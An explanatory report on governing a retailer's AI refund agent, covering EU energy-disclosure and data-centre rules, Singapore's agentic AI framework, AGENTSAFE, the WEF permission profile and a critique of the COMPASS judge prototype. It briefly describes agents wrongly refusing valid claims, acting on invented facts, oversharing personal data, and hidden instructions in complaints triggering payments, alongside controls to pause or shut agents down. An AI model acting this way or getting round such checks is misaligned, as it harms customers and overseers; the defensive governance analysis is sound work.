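Few people will see the energy figure. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, the provider gives the documentation to the AI Office and national authorities on request, and these authorities must keep it confidential. A different annex lists what the provider must tell companies that build on its model, and energy is not included. The retailer therefore has no right to the figure, even if it built the refund agent itself.

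Providers of open-source models do not have to keep this documentation unless the model poses systemic risk. A retailer that downloads an open model for digital sovereignty may therefore be using one whose provider did not have to record the energy used to train it.

It is also unclear whether "energy consumption of the model" covers anything after training. *AI, Climate, and Regulation* (2024), a legal paper, distinguishes training, which sets a model's parameters, from fine-tuning and inference. Inference means running the finished model, which is what happens during a refund. Annex XI can support either reading. The energy item may cover more than training, because the item before it is limited to computing resources used "to train the model" and the energy item has no such limit. But both items are in a list about how the provider developed the model. MLex's *AI model providers asked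 to contribute to EU study on energy consumption* (2026) describes the duty as covering training and operations.

In practice, providers can follow the narrower reading. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models includes a *Model Documentation Form*, in which a provider enters the energy used for training, in megawatt-hours, and explains how it measured or estimated the figure. The provider may write "N/A" if it lacks critical information from its computing or hardware supplier, but it should disclose what type of information is missing. For inference, the provider reports the number of computing operations needed for a sample task, such as generating 100,000 tokens, and the form has no field for energy.

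That number would be a poor guide to an agent's electricity use. *Energy Considerations of Large Language Model Inference and Efficiency Optimizations* found that simple estimates based on operation counts significantly understate real consumption. The sample task also differs from an agent's work, which is mostly rereading cached text, a process that uses a lot of energy relative to the few operations involved.

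The Commission has the power to set measurement methods that would make providers' figures comparable and verifiable, but has not yet used it. It has commissioned a study covering both training and inference, which could lead to an energy and emissions label for AI, according to Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement*. The consultation for the study closed in May 2026.

### Standards and voluntary codes

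The amended *Article 40* of the AI Act addresses energy efficiency more directly, but it places the duty on the Commission, which must ask Europe's standards bodies for documents on reducing the energy that high-risk systems use over their lifecycle and on developing general-purpose models efficiently. The standards bodies have not delivered these documents, so the detailed requirements for documenting energy efficiency remain undefined, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Energy and resource efficiency*.

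The documents will have limited force even when they arrive, because the Act does not require high-risk systems to be energy-efficient. From December 2027, the provider of a recruitment agent will have to document the computing resources it used to develop the agent, but not the electricity the agent uses to rank applicants.

Article 95 is the only one of these provisions that could apply to the refund agent. It encourages voluntary codes of conduct for any AI system, and the version on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists environmental sustainability among the possible subjects. A single deployer can write a code, which needs clear objectives and indicators. For example, the retailer could promise to cut the tokens its agent reads per settled complaint by a fifth and publish the results, but missing that target would not breach the Act.

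The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties but did not change the energy wording of Articles 40 and 53 and Annex XI. Its addition to Article 40 concerns joint standards for AI in regulated products. Article 112 offers a better opportunity for change, because it requires the Commission to report by August 2, 2028 on progress towards standards for energy-efficient models and to consider whether binding measures are needed.

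### What a data centre must report

The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive covers data centres whose computing equipment demands at least 500 kilowatts of power. By May 15 each year, their operators must report figures such as energy use, water use and waste heat to a European database, which the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) set up. The server that Luo and colleagues tested drew about 1.4 kilowatts, so a retailer would need roughly 350 such servers in its own server room before it had to report.

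The directive also requires member states to make data centres publish information about their performance, as the European Commission (2026) explains in a draft of the new rating rules. Operators can still withhold trade secrets. The EU's public dashboard shows only combined figures, so the retailer cannot use it to look up the Frankfurt data centre where its agent's model runs.

That should change in 2027. On September 21, 2026, the European Commission adopted its *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026), which would give each large data centre a public label. The European Parliament and the Council had two months to object, according to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026). That period would normally have ended in late November. Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European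 data centres* (2026), which describes the July draft, gives August 15, 2027 as the deadline for the first labels.

The label grades energy efficiency from A to G using power usage effectiveness (PUE):

PUE = energy used by the whole data centre ÷ energy used by its computing equipment

A perfect score would be 1, meaning that no electricity goes to cooling or other overheads. In the European Commission's draft *Annexes to the Delegated Act supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026), class A covers scores up to 1.15, class B up to 1.25 and class C up to 1.35, while class G covers anything above 1.9. Water use has its own A to G scale.

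PUE measures how efficiently the building supports its servers, but not how efficiently the servers are used. For example, a data centre that uses 100 megawatt-hours (MWh) for its servers and 24 MWh for overheads has a PUE of 1.24, which is class B. If its customers replaced their teams of agents with single agents, the servers might need only 50 MWh. Overheads might fall only to 14 MWh, because some of the cooling and lighting runs regardless. Total consumption would drop by 48%, but PUE would rise to 1.28, moving the data centre down to class C.

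*Draft EED delegated regulation sidesteps critical issues* (2026), by the consultancy Uptime Institute, faults the first draft for not addressing the efficiency of the computing equipment. The Commission must review the scheme by the end of 2028, and Linklaters lists indicators for computing equipment and audits of some of the reported data among the possible additions.

The label will also show where a data centre's energy comes from, but this may reveal little about the emissions from processing a refund. Under the July draft, an operator can rely on certificates for renewable power generated at a different time, in any market area connected to its own. A centre could therefore use certificates for summer solar power to offset electricity it used on a winter night. A stricter indicator, shown separately, requires the times to match.

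Peters (2026), in *EU’s First-Ever Data Centre Rating Scheme Overlooks Engineering And Geographic Realities*, raises a different objection to the scheme on behalf of the Computer & Communications Industry Association. The point about geography has some merit, since a data centre in Seville needs more cooling than one in Helsinki and will find a low PUE harder to reach. The retailer can avoid much of this problem by comparing the ratings of centres in the same region, as the Commission intends.

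None of these rules limits consumption. A data centre rated G can stay open, and even an A rating doesn't cap how much electricity it uses. The Commission is preparing minimum performance standards, with a consultation open until December 14, 2026 and a proposal planned for the second quarter of 2027, according to the European Commission's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026). Germany's 2023 energy efficiency law already requires data centres that open from July 2026 to reach a PUE of 1.2 within two years. That limits only overheads, so an agent in Frankfurt could still run its model a hundred times to settle one complaint.

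The label could still influence purchases. Linklaters expects public buyers to use it, including in sustainability assessments under the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act. The Commission's existing cloud framework gives environmental sustainability only 5% of the score, so a better label would rarely decide who wins a contract under that framework.

### Rules and standards beyond the EU

In the United States, Congress did not pass the Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act of 2024. The bill would have ordered a federal study of AI's environmental effects, asked the standards institute NIST to bring experts together on how to measure them, and created a voluntary reporting system for AI companies.

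China has concentrated on data centres. A 2024 government action plan called for new large centres to reach a PUE of 1.25 or lower by the end of 2025. Like Germany's law, the plan targets the building's overheads, and neither would have required a figure for an agent's energy use. In *Energy efficiency requirements under the EU AI Act*, the law firm White & Case expects businesses that develop or use AI to face more energy duties around the world.

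A company that wants to calculate such a figure can use an international standard, ISO/IEC 21031 (2024), which defines the "software carbon intensity" of any program:

SCI = (E × I + M) per R

E is the energy the software uses, I is the carbon intensity of the electricity and M is a share of the emissions from making the hardware. R is the unit of work, which the company chooses. Buying carbon offsets does not improve the score.

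For the refund agent, R could be one refund. At the earlier estimate of 21 Wh each, 1,000 refunds in California would emit about 4,370 g from electricity. If the hardware's share were another 600 g, the score would be about 5 g per refund. But if the agent got 200 of the refunds wrong and the retailer counted only the correct ones, the score would be 6.2 g. Two retailers using the same standard and agent could publish different scores, so each would have to state its unit clearly.

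The standard also needs a value for E, which no law makes the provider of a closed model share.

### Should providers have to disclose energy per task?

A retailer choosing between two closed models can compare their prices and test their accuracy, but can only guess at their energy use. A data centre's energy label would not help, because an efficient agent and a wasteful one can run in the same building. If providers disclosed each model's energy use, the retailer could check whether a second agent or a longer prompt was worth the extra electricity. Providers already count tokens for billing, so they do part of the necessary accounting.

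Providers have reasons to keep the figures secret. A competitor that knew a model's energy use per token could better estimate its running costs, and perhaps its size. Operators have raised similar concerns about data-centre reporting, according to DLA Piper's *EU Commission proposes new data centre sustainability rating label* (2026). But these concerns are mainly a reason to publish rounded averages. Google did so in August 2025, when it reported that the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 Wh. The figure is of little use for agents, whose tasks can involve dozens of model runs, but it suggests that a provider can disclose an average without revealing much.

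Making the figures comparable would be harder. One provider might count only its GPUs and another the whole server. The same refund could use more energy at three in the morning, when fewer customers share the server, than at noon. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and supports a voluntary star rating for their energy efficiency, considers inference much harder to measure than training. It notes that even for training, checking a figure often means trusting the developer. Regulators could solve some of this by requiring measurements of the whole server, averaged over a month, on a common set of agent tasks, but providers would then have an incentive to tune their models to those tasks.

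Some would leave agents' energy use to electricity policy. The EU caps emissions from its power stations through emissions trading. If the retailer's agent uses less electricity, a power station may need fewer emission allowances and can sell the spare ones to another polluter, so total emissions may hardly fall. Lowering the cap would reduce emissions regardless of what any retailer did. Electricity prices are unlikely to change the agent's design, since 21 Wh costs about a third of a cent at €0.15 per kilowatt-hour.

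This argument is persuasive for cutting emissions within the EU. It is weaker for an agent whose model runs in the United States, which has no national carbon price. A carbon cap also does not limit the water a data centre uses or help a buyer find out which of two products is less wasteful.

Such a buyer probably does not need energy figures for every task. A provider could publish each model's average energy use for fresh input, cached input and output tokens, and the retailer could multiply these figures by the token counts it already receives. The result would be approximate and would exclude the energy used by the payment and email tools. A large customer could ask for these figures in its next contract, but a retailer with one refund agent would have little leverage.

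## What do governance frameworks written for agents cover?

The law leaves most of the important decisions about running a refund agent to the retailer, including which tools it gets, who approves its payments and how to test it. Since late 2025 several organisations have published guides to these decisions. They largely agree that an agent should have narrow permissions and that a named person should answer for it. They give much less guidance on where the agent's data goes, and most leave out its electricity use.

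### Singapore's framework, applied to the refund agent

The most practical of these guides is the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI. Singapore's digital minister launched it at Davos in January 2026 for organisations that build or buy agents, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). IMDA published version 1.5 in May and updated it in June. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the additions include advice on systems with several agents, agents from outside suppliers and automation bias, the tendency to over-trust a system that has usually been right.

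The framework has four parts: bounding the risks, making people accountable, applying technical controls and helping users act responsibly.

To bound the risks, an organisation first rates how severe a failure would be and how likely it is. A failure by the refund agent could be severe because the agent handles addresses, changes records and sends money out of the company. Only the small sums limit the damage. Failure is more likely mainly because the agent reads whatever customers type and the retailer can see little of how the rented model works.

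IMDA points out that fixed software suits some jobs better than an agent does. For instance, if a customer cancels an order before dispatch, an ordinary program can issue the refund. For other jobs, IMDA suggests "taint tracing", or mapping every route that untrusted text can take through the system. For example, a customer's complaint enters the prompt and can then affect the amount in a payment request, the wording of an email, and a note in memory that the agent reads again later.

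The retailer then limits the agent's permissions to what the job needs. It might build the payment tool to send refunds only to the card used for the purchase. It also gives the agent its own identity, tied to a person or department, so that the logs show which refunds were the agent's and which were a clerk's. As a rule of thumb, nobody should give an agent more authority than they have themselves. A clerk who may refund €50 therefore should not set up an agent that refunds €100.

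To make people accountable, IMDA divides responsibility inside a company among the leaders who decide what agents may be used for, the team that builds them, the security team and the staff who use them. Contracts should set out the responsibilities of outside suppliers. If a supplier will not explain how it handles data, or cannot provide logs of tool calls, the company should look for another product or give the agent less access.

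Someone also has to decide which actions need approval. The framework's examples include irreversible actions such as making payments and sending messages. It also describes a lighter arrangement, in which a person approves only payments above a set amount. The retailer's €100 limit is compatible with that arrangement, whereas a literal reading of the examples would require a clerk to approve every €80 refund and the email that follows it. The framework does not explain how to choose the amount.

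One way is to compare the cost of a review with the loss it prevents:

break-even refund = cost of one review ÷ share of refunds that are wrong

If a clerk's check costs €1 and 1% of refunds are wrong, reviews save money only for refunds above €100, assuming the clerk catches every error. If an attacker finds a message that obtains a wrongful refund half the time, the threshold for those requests drops to €2. The calculation doesn't count customers whom the agent wrongly refuses. A payment limit doesn't help them, because a refusal never reaches the payment tool.

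Approval is only useful if the clerk pays attention. IMDA recommends tracking how often reviewers reject or change an action and how quickly they respond. Suppose a clerk approves 498 of 500 requests in a month and spends six seconds on each. The clerk may be rubber-stamping, or the agent may have been right 498 times. *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook by the World Economic Forum and the consultancy Capgemini, suggests telling the difference by testing reviewers on cases with known answers. If the retailer slips in 20 faulty requests and the clerk approves 15, the retailer can conclude that the clerk is rubber-stamping.

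**Technical controls.** IMDA would have the retailer test the agent before launch to see whether it finishes the task, follows policy, calls the right tools in the right order and handles errors. The retailer would also need to repeat the tests. It might run one complaint 50 times, make the order database fail in some runs, and check that the agent never pays without first finding the order.

The agent should then reach customers gradually, perhaps starting with one type of product. Alerts can stop it if it makes too many payment requests in a short time. If the approval system breaks down, the software should refuse the action by default. Later changes also need review, which may be light for a reworded instruction but full for a new model.

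**Helping users.** Customers should learn at the start of the conversation that they are dealing with an agent, what it may decide, how it uses their data and which person to contact if they disagree with it. That contact is the main protection for someone whose refund the agent wrongly refuses. Clerks need training in how agents fail, and enough practice to handle complaints without the agent's help.

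### OpenClaw and a company help desk

In May 2026 IMDA applied the four parts to OpenClaw, the open-source agent that Yan and colleagues used in their carbon estimates. OpenClaw works as a personal assistant through chat services such as Telegram and Slack and launched with limited security controls. The case study draws on experiments by two Singapore government agencies and by companies including Grab and Microsoft.

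The advice to organisations is not to use OpenClaw in its default configuration for sensitive data or financial transactions, including refunds. They should keep it off employees' main devices, tighten its permissive settings and give it its own accounts. Where possible, they should build human approval into the system instead of telling the agent to ask first. Before deployment, testers should attempt forbidden actions to see whether the restrictions block them.

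IMDA also prefers several agents with narrow roles to one with unrestricted access. This limits what an attacker gains by taking over any one of them, but it can use more electricity, as Astekin and colleagues found in their tests. The increase applies only when the agents work on the same task, so separate agents for refunds and stock control need not use more. The case study does not mention energy.

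Among the company cases, the one from Dayos, a Singapore firm that sells automation software, is the easiest to apply to refunds. Dayos replaced its own IT ticketing system with an agent. First it scored each type of ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it and whether a person could realistically check each step. The scores produced three tiers:

| Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent may do |
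|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, status questions | Resolve the ticket once the user confirms; a reviewer audits a sample later |
| 30% | Failed connections between systems | Diagnose the fault and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Security changes, new software releases | Nothing |

Questions about where a parcel is would clearly go in the top tier, and changes to the €100 limit in the bottom one. The €80 refund is harder to place. A mistake would be minor, but Dayos automates only what it can fully reverse, and a retailer cannot easily get money back from a customer. On a strict reading, a clerk would have to approve the refund. The top tier's other safeguard, the user's confirmation, fails too. It is a useful check on a password reset because the employee who asks for one wants it to work, but a customer has an incentive to confirm their own refund even if it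 is a mistake.

Dayos reports that the change took 45 days and cut licence costs by $121,000 a year. The case study gives no error rate for the agent or the system it replaced.

### How AGENTSAFE turns risks into controls

IMDA leaves each organisation to connect its risks to its controls. Khan, Joyce and Habiba (2025), who work at IBM, propose a more systematic method in *AGENTSAFE*. It starts from the AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of more than 1,600 risks compiled at MIT. A team lists everything its agent can do, matches each ability to risks in the catalogue and records the results in a register. Each entry then leads to controls in the design, while the agent runs and in later audits.

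Their worked example is a hospital agent that reads patient records. A register for the refund agent might look like this:

| Ability | Risk | Design | While running | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads complaints | Hidden instructions trigger a payment | Allow payments only for the order in question | Block requests that break the rule | Signed record of the complaint and the request |
| Opens orders | Leaks another customer's address | Restrict access to the current customer | Pause the agent if it searches more widely | Record of every order opened |
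| Pays refunds | Pays because of an invented fact | Send large or unusual refunds to a clerk | Compare the agent's plan with its assigned task | Trail from the payment back to the evidence |

The response to a problem depends on its severity. Software can slow the agent's tool calls, pause the agent, cut it off from sensitive systems or shut it down permanently. The software can also switch the agent to read-only mode, in which the refund agent could still tell customers when a parcel will arrive.

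Khan and colleagues propose measuring:

- the share of hidden-instruction attacks that the controls block
- the share of real data leaks that monitoring detects
- how often the agent acts on something the model made up
- how often an attempt to stop the agent succeeds within the time allowed
- how closely tool calls follow the written policy
- whether the agent's decisions affect some groups worse than others.

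Some of these are easier to measure in a test than in use. To calculate the share of leaks detected, the retailer has to know how many leaks occurred. A tester who planted ten leaks knows the total, but in live operation the retailer can't count the leaks it failed to detect.

The results feed into a single Risk Coverage Score, which a team can weight by the severity and likelihood of each risk, but Khan and colleagues give no weights. With equal weights, an agent that scored 99% on five measures and 45% on blocking attacks would get 90%, even though more than half of attacks could hijack it.

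A cryptographic signature on an audit record shows that nobody altered it after it was signed, but the record includes the model's own reasoning, which IMDA warns may not faithfully explain what the agent did.

Nobody can yet tell how well AGENTSAFE works, because the paper includes a test plan but no results from a real agent. The planned 50 to 100 test scenarios would also be too few for some of its targets, such as halting unauthorised access to patient records within 200 milliseconds at least 99.9% of the time. At the usual 95% confidence level, an agent that passed all 100 tests could still have a true failure rate of almost 3%, and supporting a claim of 99.9% would take about 3,000 tests without a failure.

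### A written permission for each agent

The World Economic Forum's playbook focuses on the gap between what an agent can do and what its owner has authorised. It introduces the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile (ACAP), a record that covers one agent in one workflow. A retailer that used the same software for refunds and supplier invoices would need two ACAPs.

An ACAP has seven sections, which cover the agent's purpose, its setting, its authority, the controls that enforce its limits, the evidence that it works, its incidents and changes, and the people who approved it. The authority section sorts actions into permitted, conditional and prohibited, and names who must approve each action with serious consequences. The deployment owner and the risk owner must both sign before the agent goes live. A change of tools, scope or jurisdiction requires a new approval.

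The ACAP also limits an agent called by another agent to the permissions that both hold. Suppose the refund agent asks a delivery agent to collect the broken kettle. If only the delivery agent may book couriers, it has to refuse. This stops an agent from using a more powerful agent to do work it is forbidden to do itself. But it also encourages the retailer to give the refund agent permission to book couriers, which is more authority than its job requires.

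The playbook warns that a system of individually approved agents can still break policy. The retailer's refund agent and revenue-protection agent could each have a perfect ACAP and still send a customer back and forth between them.

### Coverage of the four concerns

Inria's policy paper addresses governments as well as companies, and covers more topics in less operational detail. The OECD working paper and NIST's initiative on agent standards are too different to include in the comparison. The OECD paper deals with definitions and the uptake of agents. NIST's initiative began with general priorities and left guidance for later, according to Executive Gov.

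In the table, a "detailed measure" is one that a reader could act on without having to work out the method, and a "brief mention" names the concern or gives a general instruction. Where a concern is absent, the cell gives the closest passage:

| Framework | Data sovereignty | Energy | Legal compliance | Ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDA | **Brief mention:** suppliers' storage and use of data (2.2.1) | **Absent:** closest is a limit on excessive tool use (2.3.1) | **Brief mention:** new legal requirements as a reason to review the agent (2.3.3) | **Brief mention:** biased choices in hiring, grants and purchasing (1.2.2) |
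| Khan and colleagues | **Absent:** closest is data protection and secure connections (3.6) | **Absent:** closest is slowing down tool calls (3.5) | **Brief mention:** audit records as evidence of compliance (3.7) | **Brief mention:** a measure of unequal effects on groups (4.1) |
| World Economic Forum | **Brief mention:** a record of jurisdictions and types of data (2.1) | **Absent:** closest is a cap on spending (2.2) | **Brief mention:** evidence of human oversight under the AI Act (2.1) | **Brief mention:** compliance with the organisation's own ethics policy (2.2) |
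| Inria | **Brief mention:** domestic alternatives and several suppliers (Priority 1) | **Detailed measure:** loop limits, shallower reasoning for simple tasks, energy tests before launch (2.E) | **Detailed measure:** duties under data protection and platform law, and gaps in the AI Act (3.A to 3.D) | **Brief mention:** ethics training and a governance framework (2.F) |

Some of these marks are debatable. The World Economic Forum requires compliance staff to approve a deployment but leaves them to find out which laws apply. A spending cap is meant to save money, but it might also save electricity by stopping an agent stuck in a loop.

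No framework includes detailed measures for sovereignty. A retailer could follow IMDA's advice closely and still have a refund agent that stores its logs in Ohio and would stop working if a foreign government restricted the model. Asking suppliers how they store data should reveal where the logs are, but IMDA's framework has no guidance on what to do with that information.

The frameworks all mention ethics, but none gives a method for addressing it. Khan and colleagues describe AGENTSAFE as "ethics-grounded" but leave explicit ethical decision-making to future work. The World Economic Forum relies on each organisation's own ethics policy, so its framework offers little help to a retailer that hasn't written one.

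### Should a deployment guide cover energy and sovereignty?

The case for leaving them out is that a guide to safe deployment has a different purpose. A team trying to stop an agent from paying fraudsters needs clear advice about permissions and testing, and a chapter on carbon accounting would make that advice harder to find. Other documents can cover the rest. The World Economic Forum's *Our Reports* page lists a separate framework on AI and energy, whose three themes include "Design for Efficiency". IMDA similarly refers readers to Singapore's Cyber Security Agency for a fuller list of security controls.

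Leaving a topic to a specialised document works well when that document exists and the guide tells readers about it. For legal compliance, a company can turn to the law itself and to guides such as the one by Nannini and colleagues. But no EU rule requires anyone to measure an agent's energy use. IMDA's reading list has dozens of entries, mostly about security, governance and testing, and no title on it mentions energy. On sovereignty, the European cloud grades don't cover the email and logging services that a retailer connects to its agent.

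Deployment guides also have a practical reason to cover energy use and data location, at least briefly. The team following a guide chooses how many agents to use, how much text they read and which outside services they call. These choices largely determine how much energy the agents use and which countries their data reaches, and they are hard to change later. By the time a sustainability officer sees the electricity figures, a retailer may have built its whole process around four agents.

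IMDA could probably cover environmental cost and digital sovereignty by adding a few lines, without a carbon formula or a sovereignty grade. It already wants companies to log tool calls and question suppliers about data. It could also ask them to log token counts and to find out where each supplier stores data and what happens if the supplier withdraws.

Inria goes further and recommends an energy score for models and for combinations of agents, based on common benchmarks. Auditors would check the scores, which should not reveal trade secrets. Governments or standards bodies would need to create the scores, since no retailer could do so alone.

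### Does following a voluntary framework change outcomes?

The frameworks offer little evidence that their advice works. The World Economic Forum lists faster deployment and lower risk among the outcomes its playbook "is intended to deliver", but has no data on whether it delivers them. IMDA's case studies show that companies can put the advice into practice. However, the companies describe their own work, and IMDA asked for cases that demonstrate its framework. A company whose agent had failed despite following the advice would have little reason to volunteer.

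Most of the impressive figures don't measure the effect of the recommended controls. Cyber Sierra, a compliance software firm, reports that its agent cut the time to fill in a security questionnaire from more than 100 hours to 15 minutes, but this doesn't show whether the controls made the answers more accurate.

Some individual practices have better support. Google and three Singapore government agencies tested agents that operate a computer as a person would. One agent filled in applications for social assistance, and in a significant number of cases it included personal details that the form did not need. The logs showed that it sometimes treated everything it had been given as required. Testing the whole workflow found a fault that a review of permissions would have missed, because the agent was allowed to fill in the form. IMDA suggests more specific instructions as a possible response,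 but does not report whether anyone tried them or whether they worked.

The frameworks may well both be right, but their agreement is weaker evidence of that than it looks, because they borrow from each other. IMDA bases its distinction between an agent's range of actions and its autonomy on the World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2025), and the 2026 playbook in turn cites IMDA on how governance should vary with the setting.

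A voluntary framework can still change what companies do if customers or regulators start to expect it. The law firm Pillsbury thinks NIST's work on agents could influence procurement, supplier checks and possibly the supervision of regulated industries, as NIST's earlier standards have. Baker McKenzie already advises organisations that use agents to compare their controls with Singapore's framework. This is evidence that the frameworks influence companies, but a company can complete all the paperwork correctly and still have an agent that wrongly refuses valid claims.

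The retailer could test the recommended controls by randomly assigning similar complaints to two versions of its agent, one with those controls and one with its existing ones. If the recommended controls cut wrong decisions from 2% to 1%, the retailer would need about 2,300 complaints in each group for a good chance of detecting the difference. At 50 complaints a day, that would take three months. Rare failures, such as leaking a customer's address, would take far longer to compare, so a small retailer would have to pool its results with others.

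## Can software check an agent on sovereignty, carbon, law and ethics before it acts?

Software can already stop an agent from breaking an exact rule, such as a €100 limit on refunds. The COMPASS prototype uses a language model to score a request on sovereignty, carbon, law and ethics before the agent carries it out. It also explains the scores, but it cannot yet block or change an action, and its developers have not tested whether the scores are right. Research on other systems suggests that fixed rules work well when the facts are on record. Language models can recognise fairly clear breaches of the law, but they are much less reliable on close cases and moral questions.

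### How COMPASS works

Jean-Sébastien Dessureault and colleagues in Quebec published *COMPASS* in March 2026. Its central component, the orchestrator, passes a request to four sub-agents, one each for sovereignty, carbon, compliance and ethics. Each sub-agent uses RAG to consult reference documents on its subject, then acts as an LLM judge and returns a score from 0 to 1 with a short explanation.

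Suppose the refund agent is about to paste a customer's complaint into an American search engine. The sovereignty sub-agent might return a score of 0.25 with a note that the complaint would leave Europe, while the carbon sub-agent returns 0.8 because one search uses little electricity. A final stage would weigh the four scores and let the agent proceed only if each one reached a minimum. The paper doesn't specify the weights or the minimums, and choosing them is hard.

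Only part of this design exists:

| Step | Design | Prototype |
|---|---|---|
| Receive a request | Intercepts it before the agent responds | Scores prepared test cases, with no trial on a working agent |
| Consult documents | Latest regulations and live energy data | One fixed document for each concern |
| Score and explain | Four separate judgements | Built |
| Combine the scores | Weights and minimums | Draws a bar chart and a radar chart |
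| Choose an action | Produces one that meets all four minimums | Not built |

The missing energy data matters most for the carbon score. The prototype instead uses a research paper on how much energy language models consume, which has no current data on how clean the local grid is.

A developer would build an agent on top of the orchestrator, so that the agent inherits the orchestrator's functions. A programmer can still bypass the checks by replacing an inherited function or writing a payment request that never calls it, although Dessureault and colleagues claim that inheritance makes this technically impossible. The retailer would get a stronger guarantee by putting the check in front of the payment tool to block any unapproved request.

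### What the forty test cases showed

Dessureault and colleagues tested ten cases for each concern. The judge, a small open model from 2023 called Mistral-7B, scored each case with and without RAG. Their example case is a plan for a customer-support chatbot in Canada that stores its data there and runs on Google Gemini. A company makes that kind of decision once, when it chooses a system, whereas a refund agent may pay hundreds of refunds a day. The case also lists Gemini's country as France, although Google is American. The judge scored the case 0.25 both with and without RAG, and the score alone doesn't show whether this error affected it.

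The reference document for ethics was the Montreal Declaration for Responsible AI, a set of ethical principles. This is how the scores changed when the judge had the documents:

| Concern | Document | Rose | Fell | Unchanged | A score missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty | Government of Canada framework paper | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Carbon | Research paper on energy use | 2 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
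| Compliance | EU AI Act | 0 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Ethics | Montreal Declaration | 0 | 2 | 8 | 0 |

Every rise in a sovereignty score and every fall in a compliance score was exactly 0.25. No carbon score changed by more than 0.05. One ethics score fell by 0.25 and another by 0.05.

The changes of 0.25 are less precise than they look. The instructions describe five reference scores, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and encourage the judge to use values in between. The judge never did this for sovereignty, so 0.25 is the smallest change it made there. Without documents, 25 of the 39 scores it gave across all four concerns were exactly 0.50, including every compliance score, so these scores are not much help in choosing between plans.

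Some changes could also be due to chance. The judge ran at a temperature of 0.7, which adds randomness to its choice of words, so the same case might score differently on a second run. Dessureault and colleagues report no repeat runs. However, the documents probably did change the judgements, because chance alone would produce five changes in the same direction only once in 16 times for one concern, and once in 256 for both sovereignty and compliance.

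The test can't show whether they improved them, because it had no correct answers or human ratings to compare against. The lower compliance scores could equally mean that the AI Act exposed real problems in five of the plans or that a page of legal duties makes a small model score any plan more harshly. In two of the three compliance pairs with a missing score, the judge gave a score without the Act and none with it. That could be a failure or the right response to a case with too little information.

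### What BERTScore measures here

The paper's evidence that RAG helps comes from BERTScore, a measure of how similar two texts are in meaning. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context. The software then matches each token in one text with the most similar token in the other. Recall (R) is the average similarity for the tokens of the reference text, and precision (P) is the average for the tokens of the text under test. BERTScore combines them:

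F = 2 × P × R ÷ (P + R)

If P is 0.75 and R is 0.80, F is about 0.77, or 77%.

Dessureault and colleagues compared the judge's explanations without RAG with its explanations with RAG. The score would have been 100% if the documents had made no difference, but the scores ranged from 66.2% to 90.8%, so the explanations changed to varying degrees. A higher score here does not suggest a better answer, because the comparison was not with a reference that a person had written or approved, as it normally is.

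No similarity score could support the paper's conclusion that RAG "significantly enhances semantic coherence", because the score measures how closely two explanations resemble each other, not which is more coherent. The three lowest similarities belong to the three pairs with a missing score. An explanation that there is too little information will naturally differ from an assessment of the case, whichever is right.

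Even with a proper reference, BERTScore could give a wrong answer a high score. "The transfer is lawful because the supplier has joined the framework" and "The transfer is unlawful because the supplier has not joined the framework" share most of their words and would probably score as quite similar. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, notes that such measures may not adequately capture whether an answer is correct.

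The paper also credits RAG with reducing hallucinations, the false statements that models make up. It gives an invented Canadian privacy law as an example of what can happen without documents. But it does not count the invented facts in either set of explanations, which would have been more useful than measuring their similarity.

### Problems in the prompts

The published prompts for the sovereignty sub-agent have several weaknesses that a better model would not fix by itself.

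The model is first told to extract the most valuable information from the document, then asked "What are the document's key points?" Neither prompt mentions the case, so a retailer asking about refunds and a hospital asking about diagnoses would get much the same summary. Ordinary RAG would find different passages for each. The difference is greatest for a long law such as the AI Act, which has 113 articles. The model's output is limited to 256 tokens, or roughly 200 words. If that limit also applies to the summary, the judge may never receive the line in Annex III that makes recruitment high-risk.

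The examples in the prompt are inconsistent. One gives a score of 0.8 because "Mistral is a french model, and it is used in France". Another gives 0.9 because "Mistral is made in France and also used in France". The facts are practically the same, so the model learns from these examples that a difference of 0.1 can be meaningless. If the retailer set a minimum of 0.85, only the second would pass.

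The scoring guide's treatment of missing information is a more serious problem. A judge without enough information may give 0.0, the same score as for complete foreign control, or "N/A". If a supplier has not disclosed where it stores its logs, a 0.0 blocks the supplier, while "N/A" leaves the final stage to handle a missing score. A retailer would need a firm rule, such as holding the request until someone gets the missing information.

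The scoring guide also conflicts with the document that is supposed to inform it. The guide reserves 1.0 for local technology, hosting and governance. The Government of Canada bases sovereignty on its ability to run its systems and make its own choices about them, "regardless of where technologies are developed, hosted, or supported". A foreign service that the government could control and replace might therefore score badly under the guide despite doing well under that definition. This could be why five sovereignty scores rose once the judge had the document, although the test cannot confirm it.

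Finally, the prompt has the judge give its score before its explanation. A language model writes one token at a time, so the written explanation cannot have helped it reach the score. A clerk who reads "0.25, because the provider is American" may be reading an after-the-fact justification.

### Strengths and stated limits

Even with these flaws, a check before an action can prevent harm that an audit would only find later. A clerk can dispute a written reason more easily than a bare number, even if the reason came after the score. Separate scores also make it obvious when a low-emission option has a legal problem.

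The documents are easy to replace, which may be the most useful feature. A retailer that expanded from Canada to Belgium could swap the Canadian sovereignty paper for the European Commission's cloud framework without retraining a model. It could also replace a legal document when the law changes. The choice of documents also determines whose values the ethics score reflects, so someone has to take responsibility for that choice.

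Dessureault and colleagues acknowledge many of the limits. They call human validation essential and plan to compare the judge with experts and non-experts. They also say the judge may be biased, they need a systematic way to choose documents, and the software's ability to select actions is underdeveloped. Among other improvements, they propose having several specialised models judge each case together, but this may help less than it seems. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that using several judges does not guarantee reliability and can add variation if the judges interpret the criteria differently.

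### How reliable are language models as legal and ethical judges?

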